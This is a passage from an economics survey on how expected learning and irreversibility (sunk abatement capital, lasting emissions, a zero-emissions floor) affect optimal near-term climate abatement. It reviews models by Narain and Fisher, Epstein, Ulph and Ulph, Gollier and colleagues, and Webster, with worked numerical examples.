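An earlier version of their work does include learning. In the simulations in Narain and Fisher's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (1998), society survives the catastrophe, learns whether the damages are high or low, and can then adjust its consumption and investment.

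With a fixed chance of catastrophe, making abatement capital harder to convert raised consumption by less than 1% and so lowered investment a little. Making the gas decay more slowly reduced consumption by much more. When Narain and Fisher made both changes together, consumption fell, so the effect of slower decay outweighed the effect of sunk capital. When they let the chance of catastrophe depend on the stock of gas, the effect of sunk capital disappeared.

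This is weaker support for their view than it looks, because the two changes are hardly comparable. Narain and Fisher reduced the convertibility of capital from full to half, and the decay of the gas from 50% to 30% per period. Even at 30%, their "irreversible" gas decays much faster than carbon dioxide. A different pair of changes could have reversed the result.

In their simulations without learning, sunk capital had no effect on consumption, while slower decay already reduced it. The small effect of sunk capital therefore appears only when society can act on what it learns, but at least part of the larger effect of slow decay occurs without learning. The larger effect of lasting emissions is therefore little guide to how the prospect of learning should change abatement today.

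Fisher and Narain later built a model with two ten-year periods. At the start of the second period, before making its second decision, society learns whether there will be no warming, warming with low damages or warming with high damages. Fisher and Narain solved the model numerically, taking many of the values from DICE. In the version published in 2003, they conclude that sunk capital has a stronger effect than either the persistence of the gas or endogenous risk.

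The best first-period investment depends far more on whether society can convert abatement capital back into consumption than on how fast the gas decays. In the 2002 text, Fisher and Narain report that the best investment is about $30 billion if all of the capital can be converted and zero if none can. Changing the gas's decay rate only moves investment between about $19 billion and $20 billion. They explain that the concentration of greenhouse gases changes little in ten years at any decay rate. For the same reason, endogenous risk adds only a little to investment, though they find that it does so at every level of convertibility and decay.

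The two-decade model's results differ from those of the 1999 theory mainly because of what society can do and when. In the steady state, no one wants to convert equipment, so sunk costs don't matter, and the gas has centuries to do harm. In the two-decade model, society may learn that there will be no warming and want to recover what it spent on abatement, while the gas has only a decade to have an effect. The models address different questions, and the two-decade model is closer to the question of what to do before society learns more about warming.

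| Model | What makes emissions irreversible | What makes capital sunk | Can society act on news? | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolstad's growth model | Emissions cannot fall below zero | It wears out slowly | Yes | Capital, but the effect is small |
| Narain and Fisher, 1998 simulations | The gas decays slowly | It is hard to convert | Yes | Emissions |
| Narain and Fisher, 1999 theory | The gas decays slowly | It is hard to convert | No | Emissions |
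| Fisher and Narain, two-decade model | The gas decays slowly | It is hard to convert | Yes | Capital, by a wide margin |

But the two-decade model has its own bias. Equipment built in the first decade can be used for only one more decade, whereas a real wind farm or insulated building may last much longer. The model also leaves out any harm that today's emissions do after the second decade. Both simplifications probably make sunk capital look more important, and lasting emissions less important, than they would be over a century.

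Fisher and Narain hold learning fixed and vary irreversibility, so these dollar figures don't measure the effect of learning, which would require comparing results with and without learning. For sunk capital, the two comparisons may give similar answers, because a society that never gets good news about the climate has little reason to want its investment back. For the decay of emissions, they may differ, because a longer-lasting gas does more harm whether or not anyone learns more about the climate. The $1 billion range could therefore overstate how much lasting emissions change the response to expected learning.

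Fisher and Narain also tried Kolstad's definition in this model, treating capital as more sunk when it wears out more slowly. Optimal investment then rose instead of falling, because longer-lasting equipment is a better purchase when society is building up its equipment for the second decade. In the 1999 steady state, durability could reduce investment because society had less to replace. Durability can therefore raise or lower investment, and we learn little from either effect about how much is lost when a decision can't be reversed.

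Fisher and Narain suggest that society should favour abatement investments that it can more easily convert to other uses, and this advice holds despite the disagreements over definitions. Kolstad's temporary tax would encourage firms to make a similar choice. Both proposals change the kind of abatement that comes first, which may matter more than a small change in the total.

### When the zero floor does bind

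Pommeret and Prieur combine Kolstad's zero floor with Narain and Fisher's view of sunk costs, and get a different answer from either. In their model, emissions E produce a benefit BE and the stock of pollution M causes harm θM², where θ varies randomly over time. Society can also adopt an environmental policy at a cost it cannot recover.

Since each unit of emissions is worth the same amount B, society has no reason to cut emissions gradually. It emits nothing while θM is above a critical level and resumes emitting when θM falls to that level. The constraint that emissions cannot fall below zero therefore always matters, whereas it never did in Kolstad's growth model. This constraint alone lowers the optimal stock of pollution, and lowers it more when future harm is more uncertain.

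Adding the option to adopt a policy later can reverse this result. If the policy is cheap, the optimal stock of pollution is higher than it would be without any irreversibility, because society can act later if the harm becomes severe. If the policy is expensive, that option is worth less and society should pollute less now. In Pommeret and Prieur's calibrated model, pollution is lower than it would be without the irreversibilities. A higher sunk cost therefore makes society more reluctant to adopt the policy but favours less pollution in the meantime, whereas in the simple picture sunk costs always favour more emissions.

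Saphores and Carr find that the balance also depends on uncertainty about the future. In their model, society can pay a sunk cost to make a single permanent cut in emissions, and the future stock of pollution fluctuates randomly. When the fluctuations are small, the two irreversibilities compete and there is no simple rule, but when they are large enough, society should cut emissions immediately. Pindyck, by contrast, found that greater uncertainty about the cost of each unit of pollution is a reason to wait.

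Much of this difference may come from damages that rise ever more steeply, which make larger fluctuations more harmful on average. In one version of Saphores and Carr's model, if harm rises with the square of the stock, the discount rate is 4% and the decay rate is 1%, the expected total harm becomes infinite once the stock's volatility reaches about 24% a year. This prospect is a strong reason for a society to act now, whether or not it expects to learn more. Because the effect comes from uncertainty rather than from expected learning, it isn't evidence that lasting emissions outweigh sunk costs when learning is expected.

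Leaving abatement capital out of the model avoids having to weigh the two irreversibilities against each other. Ulph and Ulph do this, and Narain and Fisher report that expected learning still raises today's emissions in Ulph and Ulph's many-period simulations, even without sunk costs that would favor delaying abatement.

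## Ulph and Ulph: why the general theorem does not settle the climate case

The irreversibility effect, in which expected learning raises abatement, is not a general law, since expected learning lowers abatement in Ulph and Ulph's simulations. The economist Larry Epstein had already worked out in 1980 what determines the direction of the learning effect.

### Epstein's theorem

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares two decision problems that differ only in how much information will arrive before the second choice. One source of information is better than another if every possible user would do at least as well with it as with the other.

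Write V(x₁, p) for the most that the second period can be worth on average, given the first choice x₁ and the probabilities p that the decision-maker holds after the news. The slope of V with respect to x₁ is what one more unit of the first choice is worth later. Epstein's theorem has three parts:

- If this slope is a convex function of p, better news raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.
- If the slope is a concave function of p, better news lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.
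- If it is neither, some kinds of better news raise the best x₁ and others lower it.

The proof relies on the fact that revised beliefs must average out to the original belief. If we put the chance of serious damage at 50%, news may move this figure to 20% or 80%, but the revised figures must still average 50%, or we should have started from a different one. More informative news spreads the revised figures further apart. A convex curve is higher on average at two points that average 50% than it is at 50% itself. So if the slope is convex, more informative news raises the average value of one more unit of x₁, and the best x₁ rises.

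We can draw this curve for the small abatement model, in which each unit of abatement brings a benefit of either 0 or 0.8. Let p be the probability of 0.8, and let society start by abating 0.40. Suppose first that abatement can't fall by more than 0.2. When p is below 0.25, society later wants to abate less than 0.2 but can't, so an extra unit today is worth 0.8p − 0.2 later. At any higher p, it is worth nothing later. The curve rises to zero and then stays flat, which makes it concave, so expecting to learn lowers abatement today. If instead abatement can't rise by more than 0.2, the curve is flat up to p = 0.75 and then rises, which makes it convex, so expecting to learn raises abatement today.

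With both limits, the curve climbs, goes flat and climbs again, so it is neither convex nor concave. Full knowledge moves p to 0 or 1, where the curve is at −0.2 and 0.2, and with even odds the learning effect is zero. Partial learning can raise or lower the best first step, depending on which kind of discovery is possible. If researchers may prove climate change harmless but can never become more than 70% sure that it is harmful, p falls to 0 with probability 2/7 or rises to 0.7 with probability 5/7, and the best first step drops from 0.40 to 0.36. If they may prove it harmful but can never push p below 0.3, the best first step rises to 0.44.

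In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways and can't unpave it later. Leaving an acre unpaved has no extra value if the planner will later want to pave it anyway. Otherwise, its extra value is a linear function of the planner's beliefs. The extra value is therefore the larger of zero and a linear function, which is convex, so the planner paves less now when more informative news is coming. Epstein also notes that being able to tell two reports apart does not change how much to pave now if both would leave the planner wishing for more farmland than remains.

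In the abatement model and the farmland example, the first choice affects the future only by limiting the second choice. Emissions also do harm directly, which makes the climate case harder.

### A warming model without equipment

Ulph and Ulph (1997) show in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions.

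A society emits e₁ in the first period and e₂ in the second. Emitting e in a period brings a benefit of e − e²/2. The marginal benefit is 1 − e, so a society that ignored the climate would emit 1 in each period. Abatement is the reduction from that level, 1 − e. The gas does not decay, and at the end it causes damage of θ(e₁ + e₂)²/2, where θ is the unknown severity. The society has no abatement equipment and doesn't discount the future.

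In the second period, the society emits until the marginal benefit equals the marginal harm. If θ now stands for the severity it expects after the news, then

1 − e₂ = θ(e₁ + e₂), which gives e₂ = (1 − θe₁)/(1 + θ)

One more unit of first-period emissions adds to the same stock, so it does harm of

θ(e₁ + e₂) = θ(1 + e₁)/(1 + θ)

This harm rises with θ, but ever more slowly. If e₁ is ⅓, the harm from the extra unit is 0 when θ is 0, 0.67 when θ is 1, and 0.89 when θ is 2. The increase slows because the society cuts its later emissions as severity rises, and an early tonne does less damage when less gas is added after it.

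Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Without learning, the society acts on the average of 1, and its first-order condition is

1 − e₁ = (1 + e₁)/2, which gives e₁ = ⅓

With learning, the early unit does no harm if θ is 0 and harm of 2(1 + e₁)/3 if θ is 2, so

1 − e₁ = ½ × 2(1 + e₁)/3, which gives e₁ = ½

Expected learning lowers first-period abatement from 0.67 to 0.50, a large effect in a model with no sunk costs and no risk aversion. Abatement falls because a society that will learn the truth can limit the harm from its early emissions if the news is bad.

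In Epstein's terms, the slope of V is minus the harm from an early unit. The harm curve is concave, so the slope is convex, and more informative news raises emissions. If this held for every value of θ, the theorem would imply less abatement.

But the formula for e₂ becomes negative when θe₁ is greater than 1. If society can't take gas out of the air, its best choice is then to emit nothing, and the early unit does harm of θe₁, which rises in a straight line with θ. When e₁ is ⅓, this happens above θ = 3. The slope of the harm curve is about 0.08 just below that point and about 0.33 just above it. The curve flattens as θ rises to 3, then abruptly becomes steeper. It is therefore neither concave nor convex in θ, and neither is the slope of V, so the model meets neither of Epstein's conditions.

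### When the ban on negative emissions binds

Pommeret and Prieur describe the ban on negative emissions as an irreversibility in the decision process, rather than in the damage itself. The ban binds if the society would want to emit less than zero. This may happen only after very bad news, and then the society can't protect itself further by cutting later emissions. Its early emissions therefore do more harm than they would if it could remove greenhouse gas from the air, which gives it a reason to abate more at the start.

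The best first-period abatement in the example depends on how likely such news is:

| Possible severities and their odds | No learning | Learning, negative emissions allowed | Learning, negative emissions banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (80%) or 5 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 (90%) or 12 (10%) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 2 (95%) or 22 (5%) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The ban always raises abatement when the society expects to learn. In the first row, it raises abatement a lot, but expected learning still lowers abatement overall because there is a good chance that the gas is harmless. In the last row, climate change is certain to be serious and may be catastrophic, and expected learning slightly raises abatement.

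In the middle row, the learning effect is exactly zero even though the ban binds after bad news, because two opposing forces cancel. The ability to cut emissions later is a reason to abate less now, and the zero floor on those later cuts is a reason to abate more. Neither force comes from sunk abatement capital.

Ulph and Ulph derive their own sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. In the example here, the effect holds if the society would stop emitting in the second period even if it learned nothing. Bad news then can't lead to further cuts. Good news may lead the society to emit in the second period, which adds to the stock and makes each early tonne more harmful than it would be at the same severity without those later emissions. Learning therefore raises the expected harm from early emissions or leaves it unchanged.

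For an example to work, the society has to discount the future, because otherwise it would spread its emissions evenly over the two periods and never plan to stop. Suppose it gives the second period half the weight of the first, and θ is equally likely to be 2 or 6. Without learning, it abates by 0.67 and then emits nothing. With learning, it abates by 0.69.

The effect of expected learning therefore depends on when the ban binds. If it binds in the plan society would follow without news, expected learning can't lower abatement in this model. If it binds only after bad news, learning can move abatement in either direction, as the table shows. In Kolstad's growth model, the ban never binds.

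Gollier, Jullien and Treich thought it rather unlikely that society would ever want negative emissions. They saw a more realistic danger that emitting too much now would force very sharp cuts later. This was a reasonable view in 2000, but many governments have since adopted net-zero targets, so a floor at zero emissions no longer looks so remote. However, these targets usually rely on some carbon removal, which would lower the floor.

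Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2007), in *Climate change, mitigation and adaptation with uncertainty and learning*, find that the ban also matters less when society can adapt to climate change as well as cut emissions. This makes it more likely that expected learning favours less action now. If the sea rises more than expected, for instance, a country that can build sea walls has less reason to wish it could take back its past emissions.

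### The numerical model and its press coverage

Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an empirical model of global warming by Maddison (1994) to find out which way the effect goes with more realistic numbers. In the working-paper version, they report that for most parameter values, current abatement should be lower when society expects better information about damages than when it does not.

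Expected learning seems to have only a small effect. Golub and colleagues cite the study among those in which such learning hardly changes the best level of emissions. Ingham and colleagues, who include one of the Ulphs, also say that the empirical literature finds rather small effects on current policy, but they add that this may reflect economists' choice of models.

Ulph and Ulph's model contains no sunk abatement capital, so such capital can't be what offsets emissions irreversibility there. If the explanation by Golub and colleagues were complete, abatement should clearly rise in a model with emissions irreversibility alone, but it usually falls. The invented example suggests that this happens because later emission cuts limit the harm from early emissions, though the sign of the effect could have other causes in the larger model.

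Times Higher Education reported the result as a finding that cutting carbon dioxide emissions would damage the economy, and that increasing them might even be beneficial. Alistair Ulph told the publication that cuts would mean much higher fuel prices, that "we will learn more in the future", and that future preventive measures would cost less than people thought.

Ulph and Ulph's result doesn't support this reading. "More emissions" means more than in the best plan without learning, not necessarily more than current emissions. Expected learning can lower the best level of abatement and still leave it far above what governments are doing. In the example with even odds, expected learning lowers the best abatement from 0.67 to 0.50, so the society should still cut its emissions by half.

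Ulph's argument about future costs is also separate from the learning effect. If clean technology will get cheaper, that is a reason to postpone some abatement even if nobody learns more about climate damage. The argument may be a good one, but a model of learning about damages can't establish it. The working paper reports lower abatement for most parameter values but not all, so even the direction of the learning effect depends on assumptions that people could reasonably dispute.

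### How much the missing guarantee matters

The irreversibility effect may still hold in a model that meets neither of Epstein's conditions. Anthony Fisher and two co-authors made this point in defence of the effect. Narain and colleagues argue that economists have given up on the effect too easily, because Epstein's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They think the cases where it does fail are special and probably unimportant in practice.

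Ulph and Ulph are right about the logic. In the last row of the table, the slope of V is neither convex nor concave, and learning still raises abatement. The first row has the same kind of slope, but there learning lowers abatement. A fair chance that the gas turns out to be harmless is enough to produce the failure, without any unusual assumption.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, prove that for most payoff functions, the direction of the learning effect depends on the details of people's beliefs and of the news they receive. The effect has a definite direction only for a special class of functions, which includes every payoff that is linear in the unknown quantity. This is why the warming example has a clear answer when negative emissions are allowed, but a clear answer is no longer guaranteed when they are banned.

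They also give a different intuition for how expected learning affects the first choice. A person who expects good information will make fewer mistakes later, so they can accept a first choice that makes mistakes more harmful. Such a choice can look less flexible, which is the opposite of what the land example suggests. In the warming example, higher early emissions make a mistaken second choice more dangerous, but a society that knows the severity by then is less likely to make one.

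The irreversibility effect also depends on whether the irreversibility is a hard limit or a rising cost. Salanié and Treich revisit Arrow and Fisher's argument with a forest that a planner can cut in two stages. They replace the hard limits on later cutting with smooth costs that depend on how much the planner cuts in the second stage and how much forest is left. The effect remains if both cost curves bend most sharply near the old limits, so that they still act much like hard limits. If both costs are quadratic, the effect disappears, as it did with quadratic adjustment costs in the abatement model.

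### Risk aversion and prudence

So far we have assumed that society cares only about the average of benefits and damages. If society is averse to risk, learning affects today's choice in further ways, even if society can reverse every decision.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study these effects to give the precautionary principle an economic meaning. The Rio Declaration states roughly that where serious and irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Gollier and colleagues interpret this as a claim about learning. The principle has support if a society that expects scientific progress should put at least as much early effort into prevention as one that does not.

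In their model, people consume c₁ and c₂ of a good that may prove toxic. A fraction s of the first-period amount remains toxic in the second period, when each toxic unit costs x in lost consumption. Nobody knows x at the start. If people also have an income of W in the second period, they end up with

W + c₂ − x(sc₁ + c₂)

Writing C for the total exposure, sc₁ + c₂, turns this into

(W − sc₁) + (1 − x)C

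The second period is now like an investment decision. Society starts with Y = W − sc₁ and chooses how much exposure C to take on, at an uncertain return of 1 − x. Each unit consumed in the first period reduces Y by s.

Suppose that society has *constant relative risk aversion*, so that the utility of consuming w is w^(1−η)/(1−η), where a higher η means more aversion to risk. A society with twice the income then takes on twice the exposure. Making the best second choice is therefore as good as multiplying Y by some sure factor m, and better information raises m. The utility of the second period is (mY)^(1−η)/(1−η), and one more unit of Y adds

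m^(1−η) × Y^(−η)

This expression combines two opposing effects. Information makes each unit of income go further, in proportion to m, which is a reason to save more of the good for later. But it also makes society richer in the second period, so each extra unit of consumption matters less, in proportion to m^(−η).

Suppose better information raises m by 21%. If η is ½, saving a unit of income for later becomes 10% more valuable, and society should consume less of the toxic good now. If η is 2, saving becomes about 17% less valuable, and society should consume more now. If η is 1 (logarithmic utility), the two effects cancel and learning makes no difference. Epstein had found the same dividing line for a person who decides how much to save before learning the return on a later investment.

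For other utility functions v, the answer depends on *prudence*, which measures how strongly a person saves against future risk. Absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, and absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. When the risk is small, or when the unknown has only two possible values, Gollier and colleagues show that better information lowers early consumption if and only if P is at least 2A. With constant relative risk aversion, A is η/w and P is (η + 1)/w, so the condition is η + 1 ≥ 2η, or η ≤ 1, as before.

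Prudence matters because a society that will act on the news faces a future that looks more variable from today, and a prudent society prepares for this by consuming less now. Risk aversion matters because better information also makes society better off on average, which is a reason to prepare less. For larger risks with many possible outcomes, only one family of utility functions, which includes constant relative risk aversion, gives a definite answer whatever the risk.

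Whether this supports early prevention depends on η, and economists disagree widely about its value. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates from 0.1 to 100, and note that η would have to be about 30 to explain the high historical returns on shares. If η is well above 1, this model does not support the precautionary principle unless the ban on negative emissions changes the result.

They tested the ban's effect in a numerical version of the model, where x is either 0.8 or 1.15 with even odds, and news moves these odds by up to 20 percentage points. With η at ½, the most informative news lowers the best first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the ban, and to less than 2 with it. With logarithmic utility, news has no effect until it is informative enough for the ban to bind, and then it lowers consumption. With η at 2, news raises consumption if there is no ban, but with the ban, slightly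 better news can lower or raise it, depending on how informative the news already is.

The fall from 10 to 4 is a large learning effect, and irreversibility does not cause it, because the fall occurs without the ban.

Gollier and colleagues also offer a different explanation for why learning has so little effect in many climate models. Many of these models use logarithmic utility and no irreversibility constraint, and under those assumptions the learning effect in Gollier and colleagues' own model is exactly zero. This could explain the weak effects that William Nordhaus, and Alan Manne and Richard Richels, found in the 1990s, even if the effects of sunk capital and lasting emissions do not offset each other.

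However, the exact cancellation depends on damages rising in proportion to accumulated consumption. When damages rise ever more steeply, as in the warming example, learning can change the best first step a great deal even if society has no aversion to risk. Gollier and colleagues left it to later research to test their explanation in a model closer to Nordhaus's DICE. A modeller could test it by changing the utility function while keeping damages, abatement costs and the timing of the news the same. If logarithmic utility hides the learning effect, the effect should grow as η moves away from 1 and change sign as η passes through 1.

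## Webster: learning matters only if today's choice changes tomorrow's marginal costs

Mort Webster, then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, gave a simpler explanation for why anticipated learning has little effect on near-term abatement in climate models, one that doesn't depend on society's attitude to risk. Expecting to learn more later can change what we do now only if today's choice raises or lowers the marginal cost of tomorrow's, which is called a *cross-period interaction*. According to Webster, most climate models contain very little such interaction.

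### Why the second choice drops out

Let x₁ and x₂ be the emissions that a society allows in two periods, and let C₂ be all the costs of the second period, from abatement and climate damage together. If there is no interaction, the cost of one more unit of x₂ is the same whatever x₁ was. In symbols, ∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0. We can then split the second-period cost into a part for each choice:

C₂ = g(x₁, θ) + h(x₂, θ)

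A society that learns θ chooses x₂ to make h as small as possible for that θ. A society that learns nothing chooses the x₂ that makes h smallest on average. But x₁ does not appear in h, so in both cases the best first choice is the one that minimises

E[C₁(x₁, θ) + g(x₁, θ)]

and the learning effect is zero.

The term g can be very large, since it contains all the later harm from today's emissions. Suppose that damage in the warming example is θ(e₁ + e₂), rather than quadratic, and that θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1.6. An early tonne then does harm of θ however much the society emits later. The average harm is 0.8, so the condition is 1 − e₁ = 0.8, and the society emits 0.2 in the first period with or without learning. If θ turns out to be 1.6, it would like second-period emissions of −0.6 but has to stop at zero. It then regrets its irreversible first-period emissions, but expecting to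 learn θ still doesn't change how much it emits at first. Kolstad and Ulph and Ulph had suggested that damages in their models were too mild to make irreversibility matter, but in this example harsher damages would make no difference.

The proof also assumes that the first choice does not restrict which second choices are possible. The small abatement model breaks this assumption by limiting how far abatement can rise or fall, and these limits produce a learning effect without any interaction in the cost formula. The proof further assumes that the news arrives whatever society does first. If we could find out the cost of deep emission cuts only by trying them, we would have a reason to try some early. In *Sequential climate change policy*, a review of this literature, Parson and Karwat (2011) note that most studies let an early decision affect a later one only through marginal costs and benefits.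 Real governments can also create institutions, set default targets or pay for research, and so change what their successors know and can do.

### A strong interaction with no learning effect

Webster points out that an interaction is necessary for a learning effect but does not guarantee one. To see why, take the small abatement model without limits, where θ is 0 or 0.8 with even odds. Suppose that firms gain experience, so that each unit of abatement in the first period lowers the marginal cost of abatement in the second by 0.5. The society then chooses a₂ = θ + 0.5a₁, and one more unit of early abatement saves it 0.5a₂ later. The condition for the first choice is

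0.4 − a₁ + 0.5(0.4 + 0.5a₁) = 0, which gives a₁ = 0.80

The interaction doubles the best first step, from 0.40 to 0.80, but the learning effect is zero. The society will later abate by 0.4 or 1.2 with learning, and by 0.8 without it. The average is the same in both cases, so the average saving from early abatement is also the same.

The result changes if the strength of the interaction depends on what the society learns. Let the saving per unit be 0.3 if climate change is harmless and 0.7 if it is harmful, so that it still averages 0.5. The best first step without learning is still 0.80, but with learning it rises to 0.96, because experience helps most when the society will abate most. If we swap the two savings, the best first step with learning falls to 0.73.

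The learning effect is zero if costs are quadratic, there are no hard limits, and the best second choice responds to the first by the same amount whatever we learn. In the warming example with squared damages, the learning effect was large because this response varies greatly with θ. One more unit of early emissions doesn't change the best later emissions if θ is 0, but lowers them by two thirds of a unit if θ is 2.

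Webster's doctoral thesis behind this work, *Uncertainty and Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (2000), similarly states that learning biases the first choice when an interaction is present "and is uncertain". The requirement that the interaction be uncertain matters for the numerical results.

### Two regrets

Webster explains the direction of the learning effect by what society will regret once it knows how severe climate damages are. If they are mild, it will emit more than it had planned and regret the money it spent on early abatement. If they are severe, it will cut emissions further and regret having abated too little early on. Expected learning lowers early abatement if the first regret is larger on average, and raises it if the second is. If the two balance, learning has no effect on early abatement, even though today's choice changes tomorrow's marginal costs.

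Which regret is larger depends on the odds. If society expects mild damages but sees a small chance of severe ones, the regret over too little precaution is larger, because mild damages would be no great surprise. Expected learning then favours more abatement, as it did in the small model with hard limits when severe damages were unlikely. If society instead expects severe damages and sees a small chance of mild ones, the regret over wasted abatement is larger.

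But much of what society regrets has nothing to do with learning. In the model with free adjustment, a society that finds climate change harmless has wasted all its early abatement, and one that finds it harmful has abated too little. Either society would have made the same mistake without learning, so neither regret is a reason to change early abatement when learning is expected. Only regrets that arise because learning changes the second choice are a reason to do so.

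The direction of the effect also depends on how the two choices interact. Webster calls them *complements* if increasing the first makes increasing the second cheaper, and *substitutes* if it makes increasing the second more expensive. Early and late emissions are complements when a country that builds coal plants now finds it costly to cut emissions later. They are substitutes when each tonne in the air makes the next one more harmful.

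The account of the two regrets fits cases where early and later abatement are complements. A society that gets good news and emits more later will then wish it had spent less on preparing for low emissions. When they are substitutes, emitting more later makes each early tonne more harmful, which is a reason to have emitted less, so the rule about the odds can fail. In the warming example with a one-in-five chance of severe damages, expected learning lowered abatement, whereas the regret account implies a rise. The rule can also fail with complements, as it did in the small model when society paid a fixed price for each unit of change.

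### The experiment with the MIT model

Webster measured the learning effect in MIT's Integrated Global System Model, which combines an economic model of twelve world regions with a simplified model of the atmosphere and ocean. The decision-maker represents the industrialised countries that had emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol. It minimises the present value of the world's losses from abatement and climate damages, discounted at 3%. Poorer countries emit without restriction throughout.

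In 2010 the decision-maker caps emissions growth until 2019 at a rate between zero and 1.4% a year, where 1.4% amounts to no control. In 2020 the decision-maker sets a growth rate for the rest of the century, between −0.8% and 1.2% a year. The full model ran too slowly to compare so many policies, so Webster used simpler equations that reproduce its results to within about 1%.

Three quantities are uncertain, and each has a mild value with probability 0.8 and a serious one with probability 0.2. Climate sensitivity is 2.5 or 4.5 °C. The ocean mixes heat and carbon into its depths quickly or at a fifth of that rate. The damage from a given amount of warming is eight times as high in the serious case as in the mild one. Before the 2020 decision, society learns either all three values or nothing.

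The news usually changes the later policy. With probability 0.80, society learns that damages are milder than expected and emits more after 2020 than it would have without the news. With probability 0.14 it emits less, and with probability 0.06 the policy stays the same. But the best policy for 2010 is no control, with or without the news.

Webster looked hard for conditions under which expecting to learn would change today's policy. Varying the probability of high damage from 0 to 1 made no difference. Webster then raised the probabilities of high climate sensitivity and slow ocean mixing to 0.85 each, far above experts' estimates. Under those assumptions, expecting to learn led to stricter limits, but only when the probability of high damage was between 0.95 and 0.975. Extending the first period to forty years or varying the discount rate from 0 to 10% almost never made a difference.

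Another of these tests bears on the idea that the irreversibility of emissions and that of sunk abatement capital cancel out. Webster made emissions more irreversible by assuming that the ocean was certain to absorb carbon very slowly. If the two effects had been strong and evenly matched, this change should have led to more abatement when learning was expected, but it almost never did.

### What a coarse list of policies can hide

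This null result is weaker than it looks, because "no control" is the lowest option in the experiment. Suppose the first small cut in emissions would cost 10 and bring a benefit of 4 without learning and 8 with it. Learning doubles the benefit, but the best policy is still to do nothing, so Webster's experiment would not detect the effect.

There are only eight policy options for 2010, and each step between them changes the required emission cut by 15% of the full Kyoto target. Even when the best option is not at the end of the list, a learning effect much smaller than one step would usually leave it unchanged.

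Webster (2008), in *Incorporating Path Dependency into Decision-Analytic Methods*, uses a later version of the model, in which a global decision-maker chooses among six policies for 2010–2030 and learns the truth in 2030. Webster says that where expected learning does not change the best first step, this is mainly because the model offers only a few policies. With the standard odds, the best first step was again no control, with or without learning in 2030, even though perfect information before the first decision would have been worth about $79 billion. At some other odds, expected learning raised or lowered the best carbon tax for 2010.

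The recommendation of no control also depends on the assumed costs and damages. Parson and Karwat write that studies with several decision points all find that some immediate action is warranted, especially when they represent costs and damages realistically. Webster's experiment is an exception, but its best first step is the same with or without learning, so it doesn't support the idea that we should hold back because we will learn more.

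### A weak interaction or a steady one?

To find out why learning had no effect, Webster fitted a quadratic formula to the model's second-period costs, once for high damages and once for low. The terms that matter most are

high damages: 226x₂² + 177x₁x₂

low damages: 196x₂² + 161x₁x₂

Write c for the first coefficient in each line and d for the second, which measures the interaction. In Webster's simple analytical example, the first choice is proportional to E[c]/E[d]² without learning and to 1/E[d²/c] with learning. At even odds, these come to

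without learning: 211/169² = 0.00739

with learning: 1/135.4 = 0.00738

Webster concludes from the tiny gap, and from the size of the other coefficients, that the interactions in the model are "very weak".

However, the two ratios don't measure how strong the interaction is. Multiplying both values of d by ten would make each ratio a hundred times smaller but leave them as close together as before. They are close because the interaction is about the same size, relative to c, whether damages are high or low. The interaction also doesn't look especially weak, since raising x₁ by one unit lowers the best x₂ by d/2c, which is 0.39 of a unit with high damages and 0.41 with low. These two responses nearly meet the condition for a zero learning effect, which requires them to be equal.

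There is also a problem with the analytical example that the ratios come from. The first period costs ax₁, and the second costs cx₂² + dx₁x₂. Once the society has made its best second choice, the expected total is

E[a]x₁ − E[d²/c]x₁²/4

Webster sets the slope of this expression to zero and obtains x₁ = 2E[a]/E[d²/c]. But when c is positive, the squared term is negative, so the solution printed in 2000 maximises the society's cost instead of minimising it. The minimum lies at one end of the permitted range. In the abstract of the 2002 journal version, Webster no longer mentions a "simple example" with stronger interactions, though the phrase may have referred to a different experiment, on technical change. The proposition about models without interaction does not depend on this algebra.

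The whole fitted formula, which also has linear terms and a term in x₁², avoids the faulty example and gives a cost curve with a proper minimum. If we count only second-period costs and assume even odds, the best x₁ is about 6.16 without learning and 6.14 with it. Learning therefore has a real but tiny effect, about 0.2%, and this calculation does not depend on a coarse list of policies.

After bad news, the society emits less in the second period, which lowers the cost of a unit of early emissions by about 130 in the model's cost units. After good news, it emits more, which raises that cost by about 136. Each change is sizeable, but when good and bad news are equally likely, they nearly cancel, leaving an average increase of only 3.

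In the MIT model, then, the effects of good news and bad news cancel through one interaction, but this is not necessarily a cancellation between two irreversibilities. The interaction, d, combines several influences. Factories and power plants built under a loose early policy make later cuts more expensive, which pushes d down. A warmer ocean absorbs less carbon, so early emissions make later ones more harmful, which pushes d up. Since d is positive, early and late emissions are substitutes on balance. Part of this may be arithmetic, because the policies are growth rates, and a given rate adds more tonnes when emissions start from a higher level.

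We can't recover the separate influences from the fitted coefficients. A modeller could separate them by letting firms convert their old equipment freely and refitting the formula. If capital and climate were offsetting each other, d should rise sharply.

### Adding a link through technology

Webster argues that the MIT model, like most others of its time, leaves out the interactions that might matter most. Damages are one example. The model uses a formula of Nordhaus's in which each extra degree of warming does more harm than the last. But warming rises roughly with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so each extra tonne warms the planet slightly less than the one before. If damage rises with the square of warming, the two effects almost cancel. Between a doubling and a quadrupling of the pre-industrial concentration, the harm from one more tonne varies by only about 6%. Early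 emissions therefore hardly change the harm from later ones, unlike in the warming example, where damage rose with the square of the stock. A threshold beyond which damages jump would create a much stronger interaction.

A carbon price today may also lead firms to develop cleaner technology, which would lower the cost of cutting emissions later. Economists disagreed about the size of this effect, so Webster added a crude version with adjustable strength. The strength set how much the first-period policy influenced the probability that later abatement would be expensive, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the policy determined the probability completely).

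With the link strength at 0.9 and the standard odds for climate sensitivity and ocean mixing, expected learning changed the best first step over wide ranges of the probability of high damage. It made no difference when high damage was unlikely, but it made the best early limits stricter when high damage was moderately likely and looser when it was very likely. Webster reports that a weaker link still produces a noticeable difference.

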